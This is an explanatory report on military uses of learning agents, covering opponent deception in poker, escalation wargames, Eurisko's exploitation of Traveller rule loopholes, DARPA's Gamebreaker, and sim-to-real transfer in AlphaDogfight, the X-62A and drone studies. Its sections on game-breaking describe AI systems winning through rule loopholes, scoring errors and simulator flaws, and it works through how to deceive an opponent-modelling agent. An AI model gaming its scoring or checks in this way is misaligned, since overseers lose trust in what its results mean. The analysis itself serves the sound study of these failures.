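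This training needs the correct answers, which a simulator can supply but a real enemy would hide. ROA-Star also learned its summaries from human games, and the researchers then froze that part of the network, so it might misread an opponent whose early moves look human but lead to a different strategy, much as the observer in the aircraft example misreads a turn.

The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* adjusts its play during a match using a record of every completed hand against its current opponent, including the bets and any cards revealed. In Leduc poker, it won 1.10 betting units per hand against flawed styles it had met in training, and 1.16 against styles it had not. When the researchers hid the record of earlier hands, these figures fell to 0.54 and 0.52. About half of its winnings therefore depended on what it learned about the opponent from earlier hands, even when the opponent's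 style was new to it.

Those opponents did not try to mislead AlphaExploitem. The researchers assumed that flawed players keep to a fixed policy. In Kuhn poker, a smaller game with three cards, one test opponent switched between reckless and timid play every 50 hands, regardless of what AlphaExploitem did. The agent had trained partly against its own past versions, which can adapt, but the evaluation did not measure its performance against an adaptive opponent.

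An opponent that knows how the model learns can mislead it. Suppose a poker player folds to almost every raise for 50 hands, at a cost of 0.5 units per hand. An agent that models its opponent would learn to raise with weak cards. The player then starts calling with strong hands and wins 2 units per hand for the 20 hands it takes the agent to adjust. The deception costs 25 units and earns 40. If the match has a fixed length, the player can wait until the last 20 hands to switch, so that the agent has no time to recover. A player that follows an equilibrium strategy cannot be deceived this way, because it ignores the opponent's history.

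Deception can also emerge without a designer planning it. OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot, for example, learned to bait its opponents. Human players likewise base their tactics on how they expect opponents to react. After losing to AlphaStar, MaNa told DeepMind he had realised how much his play relies on "forcing mistakes" and exploiting human reactions.

In the aircraft example, an attacking aircraft can fly exactly as it would on patrol. Its behaviour is then equally likely under both goals, so even an observer with a perfect model of the machine must leave its estimate at 10 per cent. To discover the attack, the observer would need evidence that is harder to fake, such as the weapons the aircraft carries.

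### Signals in a crisis

Armed forces also use visible actions to communicate. Deterrence depends on adversaries recognising a threat, and de-escalation depends on them recognising restraint. If a machine behaves the same way whatever its owner intends, adversaries can't recognise either from its movements. If its behaviour varies with the owner's intent, but in ways adversaries don't understand, they could mistake a withdrawal for preparation for an attack.

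The American policy research organisation RAND used a wargame, in which people make decisions for the sides in an imagined conflict, to explore this problem in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which one side's action provokes the other more than it intended. RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

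But the players also chose different levels of autonomy for the machines to signal resolve and commitment. Giving a machine more freedom to act can work as a threat because it leaves the owner less chance to hold back. The rival has to know about the change, though, and can't see a software setting from outside, so the owner has to reveal it and the rival has to believe the owner.

A wargame like this can show that a chain of events is plausible and reveal choices that planners had overlooked, but it can't show how likely the events are. RAND calls its report exploratory and recommends wargaming more scenarios. To measure the effect of machine speed, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, with and without fast machines. People usually decide how the imagined machines behave in such exercises, and when they do, the game doesn't test whether anyone could read the intent behind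 a learned policy.

Later exercises have dealt with some of these limits. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that the Washington think tank ran in early 2023 as a randomised controlled trial. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the games varied how much they knew about a rival's use of AI. Random assignment makes it possible to attribute differences in their decisions to that knowledge. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players play two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis, and they answer their title's question with "We Don't Know". They could not explain the behaviour even though they had set up the game themselves, and a rival would have even less chance of explaining it during a real crisis.

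People misread one another too. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) starts from Cold War thinking about inadvertent escalation, which concerned human decisions. The fair comparison is therefore between a machine and a human commander, who may also be secretive, frightened or misinformed. People have long experience of other people, and may gain some with machines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the effect of AI may change as knowledge of these systems grows. It argues that stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the forces that could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. When both sides have them, neither has much reason to strike first because of a misread signal.

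*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* goes further, arguing that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply. The RAND wargame doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because its players still tried to signal resolve and found a new way to do it.

A machine could be easier to read than a person in one respect. An engineer with a copy of its policy can run it through the same crisis a thousand times with orders to attack and a thousand times with orders to patrol, and count the turns in each set, which nobody can do with a general. The runs with attack orders would supply the half of the data that peacetime observation can't. An owner could in principle reassure a rival by handing over a copy, but the rival could then train an adversary to beat that fixed policy.

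## Can AI find strategies that break a military wargame?

AI programs can find strategies that break a wargame. Eurisko, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed the fleets that won a national tournament in the science-fiction game Traveller in 1981 and 1982. Many of its best ideas exploited gaps in the rules, so they would probably have been useless to a real navy. Military researchers who train agents in wargames also have to determine whether any surprising win comes from a good tactic or from a mistake in the game.

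### Eurisko's fleets

Each player in the tournament had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* lists about 50 design choices per ship, including its armour, fuel and weapons. Most battles needed little tactical skill, so the better fleet usually won. The game's designers had modelled fleet design mathematically and concluded that about 20 huge ships were best. Most entrants brought similar fleets.

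Eurisko started from such a fleet. It changed the number, size or weapons of the ships, discarded illegal designs, and simulated a battle between the old fleet and the new one. It then generated general rules that could explain the result, such as "more armour is better", and checked them against earlier battles. If several rules survived, it built fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The best rules limited which changes it tried next. When designs beat one another in a circle, Eurisko kept the rules behind them but rated them lower, and tried a very different fleet.

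Researchers call such rules of thumb heuristics. Eurisko used heuristic search rather than reinforcement learning. It had no neural network that adjusted to rewards, and it stored what it learned as explicit statements that Lenat could read and delete. It resembled self-play in that each new fleet had to beat the previous one and a few random ancestors.

Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons instead of one giant gun. In the first exchange of fire in a typical battle, the enemy lost five of its 20 large ships and destroyed about 15 of Eurisko's. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the enemy had one.

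Eurisko discovered one of its fleet's strangest ships by accident. In a simulated battle, only a lifeboat survived on the losing side because the enemy could not hit it, so Eurisko added a tiny, agile ship of this kind to the fleet. If the fleet began to lose, Lenat could leave only this ship at the front, repair the others behind it and restart the battle. When he explained this to his opponent in the final, the opponent surrendered without fighting.

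*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes fighters that carried just enough equipment to reach the battle without a carrier, then dropped it. The clearest loophole was a rule that a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 people to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

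The organisers changed the rules for 1982, banning repairs among other things. Eurisko won again with a new fleet made up mainly of very fast ships with no armour. Lenat reports that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One loophole led to a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the journalist George Johnson (1984) adds that the final rules came out only about a week before the tournament. Eurisko could adapt quickly because some of its heuristics were general, such as one that favoured nearly extreme designs over completely extreme ones. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers threatened to end the tournaments if Eurisko won a third time, so Lenat withdrew.

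### How much did Lenat contribute?

Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40 per cent. He had entered 146 concepts by hand, including weapons, damage and how to play a game. Eurisko then ran for 1,300 hours. About every 12 hours of machine time, he deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. According to Lenat, the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he recognised the value of some it had underrated and kept it from wasting time on mistakes.

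The 60/40 split is Lenat's estimate, and he reports no experiment in which Eurisko ran without his help. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, an online proposal, suggests that the victory reveals more about Traveller than about Eurisko, because a game decided by fleet design may suit any program that can simulate many battles. Lenat's account gives this some support, since a similar but less extreme fleet took second place in 1981.

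Researchers may now be able to test this. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives*, by White_Flame, describes the late 2023 discovery of Eurisko's code and some Traveller files. Another enthusiast has since run Eurisko with almost no changes.

Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found "unrealistic loopholes" and that few of its discoveries might apply to real ships. He also explained that a program that learns in a simulator can learn only about the world the simulator defines. If the simulator follows Newton's laws, for instance, no number of experiments in it will lead the program to relativity.

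### Telling a tactic from an error

To search automatically for game-breaking strategies, researchers first choose a measure of success, such as the share of games won, and a baseline opponent. They then train an agent against that opponent or search through possible plans. They look for lopsided results, such as one side winning 95 per cent of games between forces that should be equal. People who know the simulator and the military problem then study the games to find the cause.

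In an invented game, two navies each have 40 credits to spend on destroyers, which cost 10, and rowing boats, which cost 1. Each round, both sides fire at once, and each destroyer launches one missile. The simulator assigns each missile a different target, chosen at random from all the enemy's vessels, and every missile sinks its target. The last side afloat wins. A search finds that a fleet of three destroyers and ten rowing boats beats the baseline fleet of four destroyers in 98.6 per cent of battles.

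In the first round, the three destroyers sink three of the baseline's four ships, while the baseline's missiles hit four of the other side's 13 vessels. Only ten of the 715 possible sets of four vessels include all three destroyers, so the chance that all three are hit is 1.4 per cent. In every other case, at least one destroyer survives to sink the baseline's last ship in the next round.

If players can choose only between these two fleets, adding boats is a dominant strategy, or one that is better whatever the opponent chooses. If a draw counts as half a win, adding boats raises a player's expected score from 50 to 98.6 per cent against four destroyers, and from 1.4 to 50 per cent against a fleet with boats.

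An analyst would probably suspect the targeting rule. If missiles aimed at destroyers first, the baseline would sink all three in the first round, keep one of its own and always win. The strategy therefore depends on the rule, but the rule could still be right. Navies do use decoys, and the boats are a sound tactic if the real missile can't distinguish a rowing boat from a destroyer. If it can, the simulator is wrong. The analyst needs evidence about the real missile to find out, and running more simulated battles won't provide it.

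The score can also fail to measure what a navy wants, even if the simulator represents the fighting perfectly. Suppose the winner is the side with more vessels after two rounds. A player could then buy 40 rowing boats, lose eight to the baseline's missiles and win by 32 to 4 without firing.

Each possible cause calls for a different test:

| Possible cause | Test | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
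| Modelling error | Compare the suspect rule with real evidence, correct it and replay the games | The advantage disappears |
| Scoring error | Score the same games by what commanders actually want | Wins become losses |
| Weak baseline | Train a new opponent against the strategy | The new opponent finds an easy answer |

A strategy that passes all three tests may be a sound tactic, but it could still depend on a flawed rule that analysts did not think to question. OpenAI's researchers, for example, did not foresee that their movement rule would let hide-and-seek agents ride on boxes.

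### DARPA's Gamebreaker programme

In 2020, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began paying teams to automate this kind of search. Its solicitation, *Gamebreaker*, calls a game balanced if players of equal skill each win about half the time. Commercial game studios want balance because it makes games more entertaining, but armed forces want an advantage. DARPA asked the teams to measure balance, find what affected it most, and predict the effect of changes such as a new weapon, so the search covered the game's rules as well as ways of playing it.

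Each team could receive up to $1 million over 18 months and had to test its method on two games. DARPA also planned to supply its own rule changes, partly "to avoid trivial or absurd solutions". This would help show whether a method worked on changes its developers had not chosen, but not whether the game was realistic.

DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020) lists nine teams, five of which chose StarCraft II as one of their games. Lockheed Martin's team included Cycorp, a company Lenat founded after his work on Eurisko. Northrop Grumman's team used Command: Modern Operations, a commercial simulation of modern warfare. The programme manager, Dan Javorsek, hoped the methods might later create imbalance in the Defense Department's own wargames. Breaking Defense (2020) quoted a more confident statement that the methods were expected to apply directly to the armed services' operational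 concepts.

The published results are more modest. Avila, Fonoberova and colleagues (2021), in *Game Balancing using Koopman-based Learning*, studied a small StarCraft II battle between human soldiers, called marines, and alien roaches. They varied the health and attack strength of each side by up to 50 per cent, creating 601 versions of the game, and simulated each version ten times. From these 6,010 games, they built a model that predicts how a battle develops. They then used it to search for settings that minimise

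J = Σ (mₖ − rₖ)² over steps k = 15 to 20,

where mₖ and rₖ are the shares of their starting health that the marines and roaches still have at step k. A value near zero means that the two sides are wearing down at about the same rate.

The marines' attack strength affected the results far more than the other three settings did. Avila and colleagues note that this matches a well-known StarCraft tactic of improving the marines' attack early. The match suggests the method can detect a real effect, but players had already found the tactic without it. The choice of measures also favoured this result, because one counted only dead roaches and the other added ten points for each dead roach and subtracted one for each dead marine.

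The same pretrained agents played every version of the game. This kept the comparison simple, but agents trained on the original settings might not have used a stronger weapon well. Avila and colleagues assumed that the two sides remained about equally skilled across settings. If they had retrained the agents for each version, a different setting might have mattered most.

*Understanding Game Balance in Mosaic Warfare with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (DeLaurentis, Raz and colleagues, 2020), by a team at Purdue University, used microRTS, a simplified strategy game. The team trained a neural network on games between copies of the same program to predict, at each moment, who would win. The network's inputs were a picture of the map and 15 numbers, including each side's total health and number of units. A second method, SHAP, estimated how much each input contributed to the prediction.

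In one example, the most important inputs were the first player's horizontal position and the second player's health and units. The researchers then moved the first player's units towards the enemy base and reduced the enemy's health during the game. Such interventions are needed because SHAP explains the network's prediction, and that prediction may rely on something that accompanies victory without causing it. For example, an army may be near the enemy's base because it is already winning. Any player would also expect the factors found here to matter.

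DARPA lists Gamebreaker as complete, but its programme page reports no results. The published studies show that teams could measure what unbalances a small game. They do not report a new tactic that military experts judged sound.

### Learning agents in military wargames

The Naval Postgraduate School developed Atlatl, a wargame in which red and blue units take turns on a hexagonal grid, for research on learning agents. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), a dissertation that uses Atlatl, describes its combat model as deliberately simple, allowing experiments that would be impossible in a detailed military simulator. According to *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (2024), the score depends on kills, losses and holding urban areas, and the urban areas represent all operations to seize and hold ground. An agent that wins may therefore have learned to collect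 points for cities without learning to hold a bridge or a hill.

*Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (2025) tested whether agents in Atlatl could rely on their own estimates of success. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward from each action. If it fully succeeds in a zero-sum game, it gives a player a security policy, which earns at least its estimated value against any opponent. The researchers trained a policy for each side and tested it against 16 hand-written opponents.

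The blue policy earned at least its estimated value against all 16 opponents, but the red policy fell below its estimate against some of them, even though none had been trained to exploit it. The proposed remedy is to include chosen opponents in training so the policy learns to defend against them. This is useful when planners know what they may face, but a real enemy could use a strategy that was not included in training.

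The US Army has used StarCraft II to study command and control, the work of directing forces in battle. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) makes the case for such games but acknowledges that the use of machine learning in real command is still debated. Army researchers later used a militarised version of StarCraft II to compare reinforcement-learning agents with COA-GPT, which uses a language model to write courses of action, the military term for possible plans. Hung, Hare and Rinderspacher of the Army Research Laboratory describe ARL Battlespace, a wargame in which people and AI agents can play on the same team.

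Agents have also played Command: Modern Operations, a commercial simulator. NSIN (2021), a Defense Department innovation office, reported on a contest in which five finalists worked with it. The winning team, Gradient J, received $100,000 for agents that completed several scenarios with "competent results". That is far below the superhuman level that self-play has reached in other games, and a merely competent agent may miss flaws that a stronger one would exploit.

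### Language models as players and judges

A language model can play a new game from a written description of its rules, without long training. *RuleSmith* (2026) used language models as players to balance a strategy game between an Empire and a group of Nomads. With the designers' settings, the Empire won every game. An optimiser then changed many settings together. For example, it raised the damage done by Nomad units from 1 to 3 and their cost from 3 to 8, and reduced the health of the Empire's soldiers from 13 to 9. The imbalance fell from 1.00 to 0.02, on a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 is completely one-sided.

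The players used a fairly small model with eight billion parameters. The new rules were balanced for these players, but a stronger player might find a strategy that makes the game one-sided again. The settings also changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most.

Testing one setting at a time, or only widely spaced values, can miss where a game becomes unbalanced. *Where Does Balance Break?* (2026) varied a character's attack power and speed together and mapped how often the character won. The boundary between balanced and unbalanced games was a curved band, so a small increase in attack could be harmless at one speed and decisive at another.

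*IFPV* (2026) warns that a language model used to judge military plans may approve one because its description sounds plausible, if the model isn't closely connected to a detailed simulator. Its proposed system therefore tests plans against an opponent in simulation. This can reveal practical failures that a written review misses, but the result still depends on the simulator and how plans are scored. *WARBENCH* (2026) cautions that rewarding only enemy casualties or captured territory may repeat old mistakes of attrition warfare, in which each side tries to wear the other down. It also argues for testing whether models respect legal and ethical limits.

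### Finding flaws and finding tactics

Planners can use these searches to find flaws in a wargame before they rely on it, or to find tactics for real forces. A loophole like Eurisko's 101-person crew is useful for the first purpose, because the organisers can correct the rule, but it is not a tactic that real forces could use. The same search can serve both purposes if people investigate why each strategy won before deciding how to use it.

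Using AI to search for wargame strategies is risky because the search keeps any plan that wins, including plans that win through errors in the model. A more powerful search will find more of these errors along with more good tactics. Commanders may also find a strange plan more credible once they have heard about AlphaGo's move 37. But Go's rules are exact, so a move that wins in a computer game also wins on a real board, while a wargame's rules are estimates of how weapons, terrain and people behave.

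The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. If analysts reject a sound tactic as a loophole, their side loses an opportunity, but they can test the idea again later. If they accept a loophole as a tactic, their side may buy the wrong weapons or send people into battle with a plan that can't work.

There appears to be no public case of an armed force confirming, in a field exercise or in combat, a strategy that a learning agent found in a wargame. Such a case could exist in secret. Agents like those in AlphaDogfight, DARPA's simulated air-combat contest, tackle a narrower problem, because they fly a single aircraft rather than plan a campaign.

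## Do strategies learned in simulation work in the physical world?

Some strategies learned in simulation work in the physical world. Drones flown by policies trained entirely in simulation have outraced a five-time Swiss champion, and learned agents have flown a modified F-16 in practice dogfights. But these flights mainly tested whether the policies could handle real physics. A policy's weaknesses remain when engineers load it onto a real aircraft, so an opponent who has found one may be able to exploit it in flight.

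### The gap between simulation and hardware

The same command can move a simulated drone and a real one differently, a problem known as the simulation-to-reality gap. Part of the gap comes from turbulence, which designers usually approximate because simulating it accurately takes so much computation. Another part comes from delays in motors and radio links. A drone flying at 22 metres per second travels 88 centimetres during a 40-millisecond delay. Real sensors also measure positions with small errors, while a simulator can supply exact positions.

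Several drones flying close together disturb one another's air. To model this, the University of Zurich team behind *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* simulated 96 particles streaming down from each rotor at every time step. The particles start at a speed of

v = √(T / 2ρA),

where T is the propeller's thrust, ρ is the density of air and A is the area the propeller sweeps. For the team's 220-gram drones, which have four three-inch propellers, this gives about 7 metres per second when hovering and 18 at full thrust. The team calls the model a very coarse approximation, but it does teach a policy that flying under another drone is risky.

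Engineers have two main remedies for the gap. In system identification, they measure the real hardware and set the simulator to match. For *AgilePE*, a project on drones that chase each other, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave their simulated drones a response time of 45 milliseconds for thrust and 30 for rotation. In domain randomisation, engineers vary the simulated physics during training, so the policy must work across a range of conditions that should include the real one. The Zurich team varied thrust, drag and inertia by up to 10 per cent and mass by up to 5 per cent, and added a random delay of up to 40 milliseconds.

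Tang and colleagues cite earlier work on small drones which found that accurate system identification was essential and that indiscriminate randomisation could make flight worse. One likely reason is that a policy trained for very different drones has to fly more cautiously than any one of them requires.

Both projects achieved zero-shot transfer, meaning that the policies flew real drones with no further training.

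### Which exploits should survive

Domain randomisation should remove simulator exploits that depend on exact physical values. Suppose a simulated drone can gain extra speed through a trick that works only when the motor delay is between 20 and 22 milliseconds. The trick always works if the delay is fixed at 21 milliseconds, but it works in only 5 per cent of episodes if randomisation varies the delay evenly between 0 and 40. If success is rewarded with 1 and failure with −1, the average reward for trying the trick is then −0.9, so training discourages it.

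Even when the simulator is varied during training, agents can still exploit a flaw shared by every version. In hide-and-seek, the walls, boxes and starting positions varied, but seekers still learned to surf on boxes because the faulty movement rule never changed. System identification is similarly limited because it corrects only what engineers think to measure. Trials on hardware could expose the remaining flaws.

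Designers can also remove a class of exploits by simplifying the simulator. Tang and colleagues bypassed their physics engine's calculation of forces between touching objects and ended each episode when the drones collided. A policy therefore can't do what Karl Sims's jumping creatures did, which was to gain speed when the simulator forced overlapping objects apart. The simplification also makes the simulator less realistic, since the equation of motion that Tang and colleagues give includes thrust and gravity but no drag.

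Neither remedy removes an exploit of an opponent's weakness, because engineers copy the opponent's network unchanged onto the real drone. A pursuing drone that always turns the wrong way when its target slows down will probably make the same mistake whether it weighs 200 grams or 220.

Sensor noise could still weaken some opponent exploits. The humanoid runner that fell over when it observed a contorted blocker was reacting to exact measurements from a simulator, and noise might have disrupted the effect. Noise would protect less against an attack like the one on KataGo. That attack exploited a general flaw in KataGo's play, so a person could adapt it to new positions.

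### AlphaDogfight

The best-known victory of a learned agent over a fighter pilot took place in a simulator. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built it for DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, in which agents from eight teams fought one-on-one dogfights in simulated F-16s. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the practice opponents that APL supplied. The simplest flew straight and level, and the most advanced had learned by self-play against saved versions of itself, facing the stronger ones more often.

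The teams' methods varied. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes a competitor that switched between several learned policies, each specialised for a different part of a fight.

In August 2020, the agent from Heron Systems, a small defence contractor, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4 in the final. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, 5–0 while he flew in a virtual-reality headset. Heron's agent relied on very accurate gun attacks from the front, often scoring a kill as the two aircraft first met. Banger used manoeuvres like those F-16 pilots normally fly. He survived the early passes only in the fifth fight, which he prolonged by turning sharply up or down, out of the circle the two aircraft had been flying.

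It is unclear whether the head-on attack was a novel strategy or a simulator exploit. The agent had "perfect state information", which DeMay and colleagues list among the contest's unrealistic features. A gun attack on an approaching jet leaves very little time to aim, so knowing the jet's exact position and speed is especially valuable. There was also no real risk of collision, whereas two real jets that fly straight at each other may both be lost, even if one pilot fires first.

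Researchers could settle the question by retraining the agent with realistic sensor errors and a heavy penalty for collisions. If it still attacked head-on and won, the tactic would look sound. They would also need to test the agent against more opponents, because Banger had only five fights to find a way to beat it. He lasted longest in the last fight. That could be chance, but OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot also beat top professionals before other players found reliable ways to defeat it.

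### Learned agents in a real F-16

DARPA next moved agents into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in December 2022. Agents from four organisations, including APL, fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons, with a safety pilot on board. Programme manager Ryan Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results. In the same series of tests, the Air Force's research laboratory (AFRL) flew its own agents in longer-range fights against a simulated enemy.

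In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the testers started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose encounters. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in about 1.1 seconds.

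The agents also had to respect limits that AlphaDogfight lacked. Testers checked whether the agents stayed within the aircraft's safe flying range, avoided collisions with the ground and other aircraft, and followed the rules for combat training. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. This is good evidence that a learned agent can fly a fighter safely under supervision, but weaker evidence that tactics learned in simulation work in real aircraft, because safety rules may forbid the moves that won in simulation.

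The team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that engineers loaded new software while the aircraft waited to take off and switched between versions of an agent in the air. Quick changes help engineers correct differences between simulation and flight. They also give a human opponent little chance to find weaknesses in one fixed policy.

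Officials withheld the number of dogfights the AI won, citing national security. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He was describing a DARPA briefing on contests between crewed and uncrewed fighters, and did not say which tests he meant. James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, told reporters that the agents sometimes behaved in ways the testers did not expect. He did not describe the behaviour, so outsiders can't judge whether it included any new tactics.

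The Aviationist (2026) reported in February that a Lockheed Martin agent had practised evading missiles in billions of simulated missions before flying more than 100 test points on the X-62A. Engineers used data from the flights to correct the simulation. Students at the Test Pilot School also gave feedback on software that monitors whether an agent behaves in flight as it did in simulation. Lockheed Martin called the transfer robust, but the article includes no success rate for the evasions.

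Before April 2026, the X-62A's agents had a large advantage over an ordinary pilot because they did not have to find their target with real sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this among the gaps in X-62A testing, along with the lack of uncooperative opponents. Flights in April 2026 filled the first gap. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes an agent that used an infrared sensor to follow a real T-38 jet and steer the X-62A into position to intercept it. The agent completed 27 intercepts over eight flights. Lockheed Martin did not report any failed attempts or whether the T-38 tried to escape.

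A parallel programme tested safety rules that keep an agent within limits set by its operators, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). The Air Force plans to add a radar next.

### Racing drones

The Zurich racing study provides much more detailed evidence than the fighter flights, because the researchers published the training method and the race results. Their policy trained for about 27 hours on one graphics processor, against its own past versions and the fixed league of 20 other policies. It met recent versions more often than early ones, and by the end the newest saved version was about 37 times as likely to appear as the oldest.

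The team compared training methods in 64,000 simulated races between four drones. Policies that had trained alone flew the fastest laps, at 4.93 seconds on average, and took the most first places, but crashed before the finish in most races. The league policies averaged 4.96 seconds and crashed least. Policies that trained only against their own past versions averaged 5.06 seconds and completed about 80 per cent of the race. Facing reckless and unfamiliar opponents seems to have made the league policies faster and safer than those that trained only against their past versions.

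Another group of four policies had trained together from the start, each with its own network. They avoided one another almost perfectly because each followed a different path around the track. But when the researchers raced each policy against copies of itself, it completed only about 60 per cent of the race on average. Each policy had learned to avoid its particular training partners, and its copies all followed the same path. The simulated physics had not changed, so better simulated aerodynamics would not have fixed the problem.

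The league policy completed about 90 per cent of the race against three copies of itself. With eight drones on the track, twice as many as in training, this fell to 56 per cent.

The researchers then raced the league policy on real drones against Marvin Schaepper, the Swiss champion. The indoor track was 75 metres long with seven gates, and each race lasted three laps. "Completion" in the table is the average share of the race a pilot flew before crashing or finishing.

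| Race | Races or trials | League policy's completion | Schaepper's completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying alone | 13 for the policy, 10 for Schaepper | 100% | 100% |
| One drone against Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 53% |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 4 | 92% | 58% |

Schaepper finished ahead of an autonomous drone only once, when two of the autonomous drones collided and he came second. Flying alone, he completed three laps in 17.1 seconds at best, compared with 16.1 for the policy. The researchers conclude that he took more risks when he was behind, and Schaepper said a poor start often forces a pilot to do so. Still, the comparison covers only nine races against one person. He also flew by video from his drone's camera, while the policy received the position and velocity of every drone from 42 cameras around the arena.

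During training, the policies learned to block opponents and to yield when overtaking was unsafe. The reward had no direct term for either behaviour, but it included a small bonus for race position and penalties for collisions and for flying too close to another drone. The researchers' claim that the policies learned safe behaviour without explicit safety constraints is true only in the sense that no fixed rule overrode the policies' commands. Increasing the penalty for flying close made the drones safer and slower.

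To study how the policy accounted for danger, the team used the second network from training, which predicts future reward. They changed only one drone's position in the network's input. The predicted reward fell when that position was near other drones or in the space ahead of them, so the prediction reflected where those drones would go. The real races included several successful overtakes, but these were infrequent because all the drones were already flying close to the fastest possible line.

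### Pursuit and evasion

Tang and colleagues studied a more directly adversarial game, in which a pursuer tries to get close to an evader while keeping it within the pursuer's forward cone of vision, and the evader tries to get away. Each policy controls total thrust and rotation rate, and a flight controller turns these commands into motor speeds.

Under plain self-play, the pursuer and evader first developed a series of moves and countermoves. Later in training, the evader stopped finding ways to counter the pursuer. The in-view rate, which measures how well the pursuer kept its target in sight, rose above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1 in every run. Tang and colleagues interpret this as a collapse of the evader's strategy.

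Tang and colleagues then trained both sides with PFSP, which chose past opponents by win rate. The final pursuer kept an in-view rate above 0.82 against every saved version of the evader, which is good evidence that it had not forgotten how to follow earlier opponents. But a high in-view rate can mean either a strong pursuer or a weak evader, so this result alone doesn't show that PFSP prevented the evader's collapse. They also report that PFSP made the agents slightly more vulnerable to simple hand-written opponents.

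An evader slipped behind its pursuer both in simulation and on real quadrotor drones. In simulation, an evader trained by self-play faced a pursuer hand-coded to always turn directly towards it. The evader dashed behind the pursuer, slowed until the pursuer began to turn, and then circled to stay out of its view. In one real flight, the evader dashed to one side of the arena, reversed direction and slipped behind the pursuer. In another, it escaped from view by swerving rapidly left and right.

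The real flights make it unlikely that the flanking move depends on an error in the simulated physics, but it could still exploit a weakness in this particular opponent. Any pursuer that has to turn to see its target is vulnerable to some degree, which suggests the tactic is sound. However, waiting behind the pursuer works best if the pursuer reacts predictably, and the edge of the arena may also have limited the pursuer's choices. Tang and colleagues show the manoeuvres but don't report how often they succeeded. A stronger test would pit the same evader against several separately trained pursuers and count its escapes.

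The drones in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* have flown only in simulation, but their behaviour shows how an arena can shape tactics. Three pursuers try to catch one evader within ten seconds. At first, the evader flew close to the walls, where the pursuers tended not to follow because leaving the arena ended the episode with a penalty. The researchers then penalised the evader, but not the pursuers, for entering a buffer zone along each wall. After this change, the pursuers learned to push the evader towards the zone and catch it as it turned away.

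A pursuit strategy that exploits an artificial boundary and the evader's learned habit of avoiding it would fail in open sky, even if the simulator modelled wind accurately. System identification and domain randomisation would not remove this strategy, because neither changes the rules of the task.

The same study shows that narrow training can fail badly even without a gap between simulation and the physical world. Pursuers that had trained only against a hand-written evader caught it in 65.2 per cent of episodes. Against an evader trained with PFSP, they succeeded in only 3.5 per cent, and in 84.3 per cent at least one pursuer crashed while the evader stayed in the air. Pursuers trained with PFSP caught that evader in 88.4 per cent of episodes, but they had trained in the same process as the evader, which probably helped them.

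Direct control of thrust and rotation also mattered. Pursuers trained with PFSP that could command only velocity caught the same evader in 17.7 per cent of episodes. Direct control allows more agile flight, but it makes a policy depend more on how accurately the simulator models the drone's response. The researchers plan to test their policies on real drones next.

### What these contests left out

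None of the published tests comes close to a fight between two hidden, uncooperative opponents. Most supplied the agents with information that a real opponent would try to conceal:

| Contest | Setting | How the agent located others | Most aircraft at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight | Simulator | Exact data from the simulator | 2 |
| X-62A intercepts, 2026 | Real flight over California | Infrared sensor on the aircraft | 2 |
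| Zurich racing | Indoor track, 75 metres long | 42 motion-capture cameras | 4 in real races |
| AgilePE | Simulated arena of 6 × 6 × 3 metres, then indoor flights | Motion capture in the real flights | 2 |
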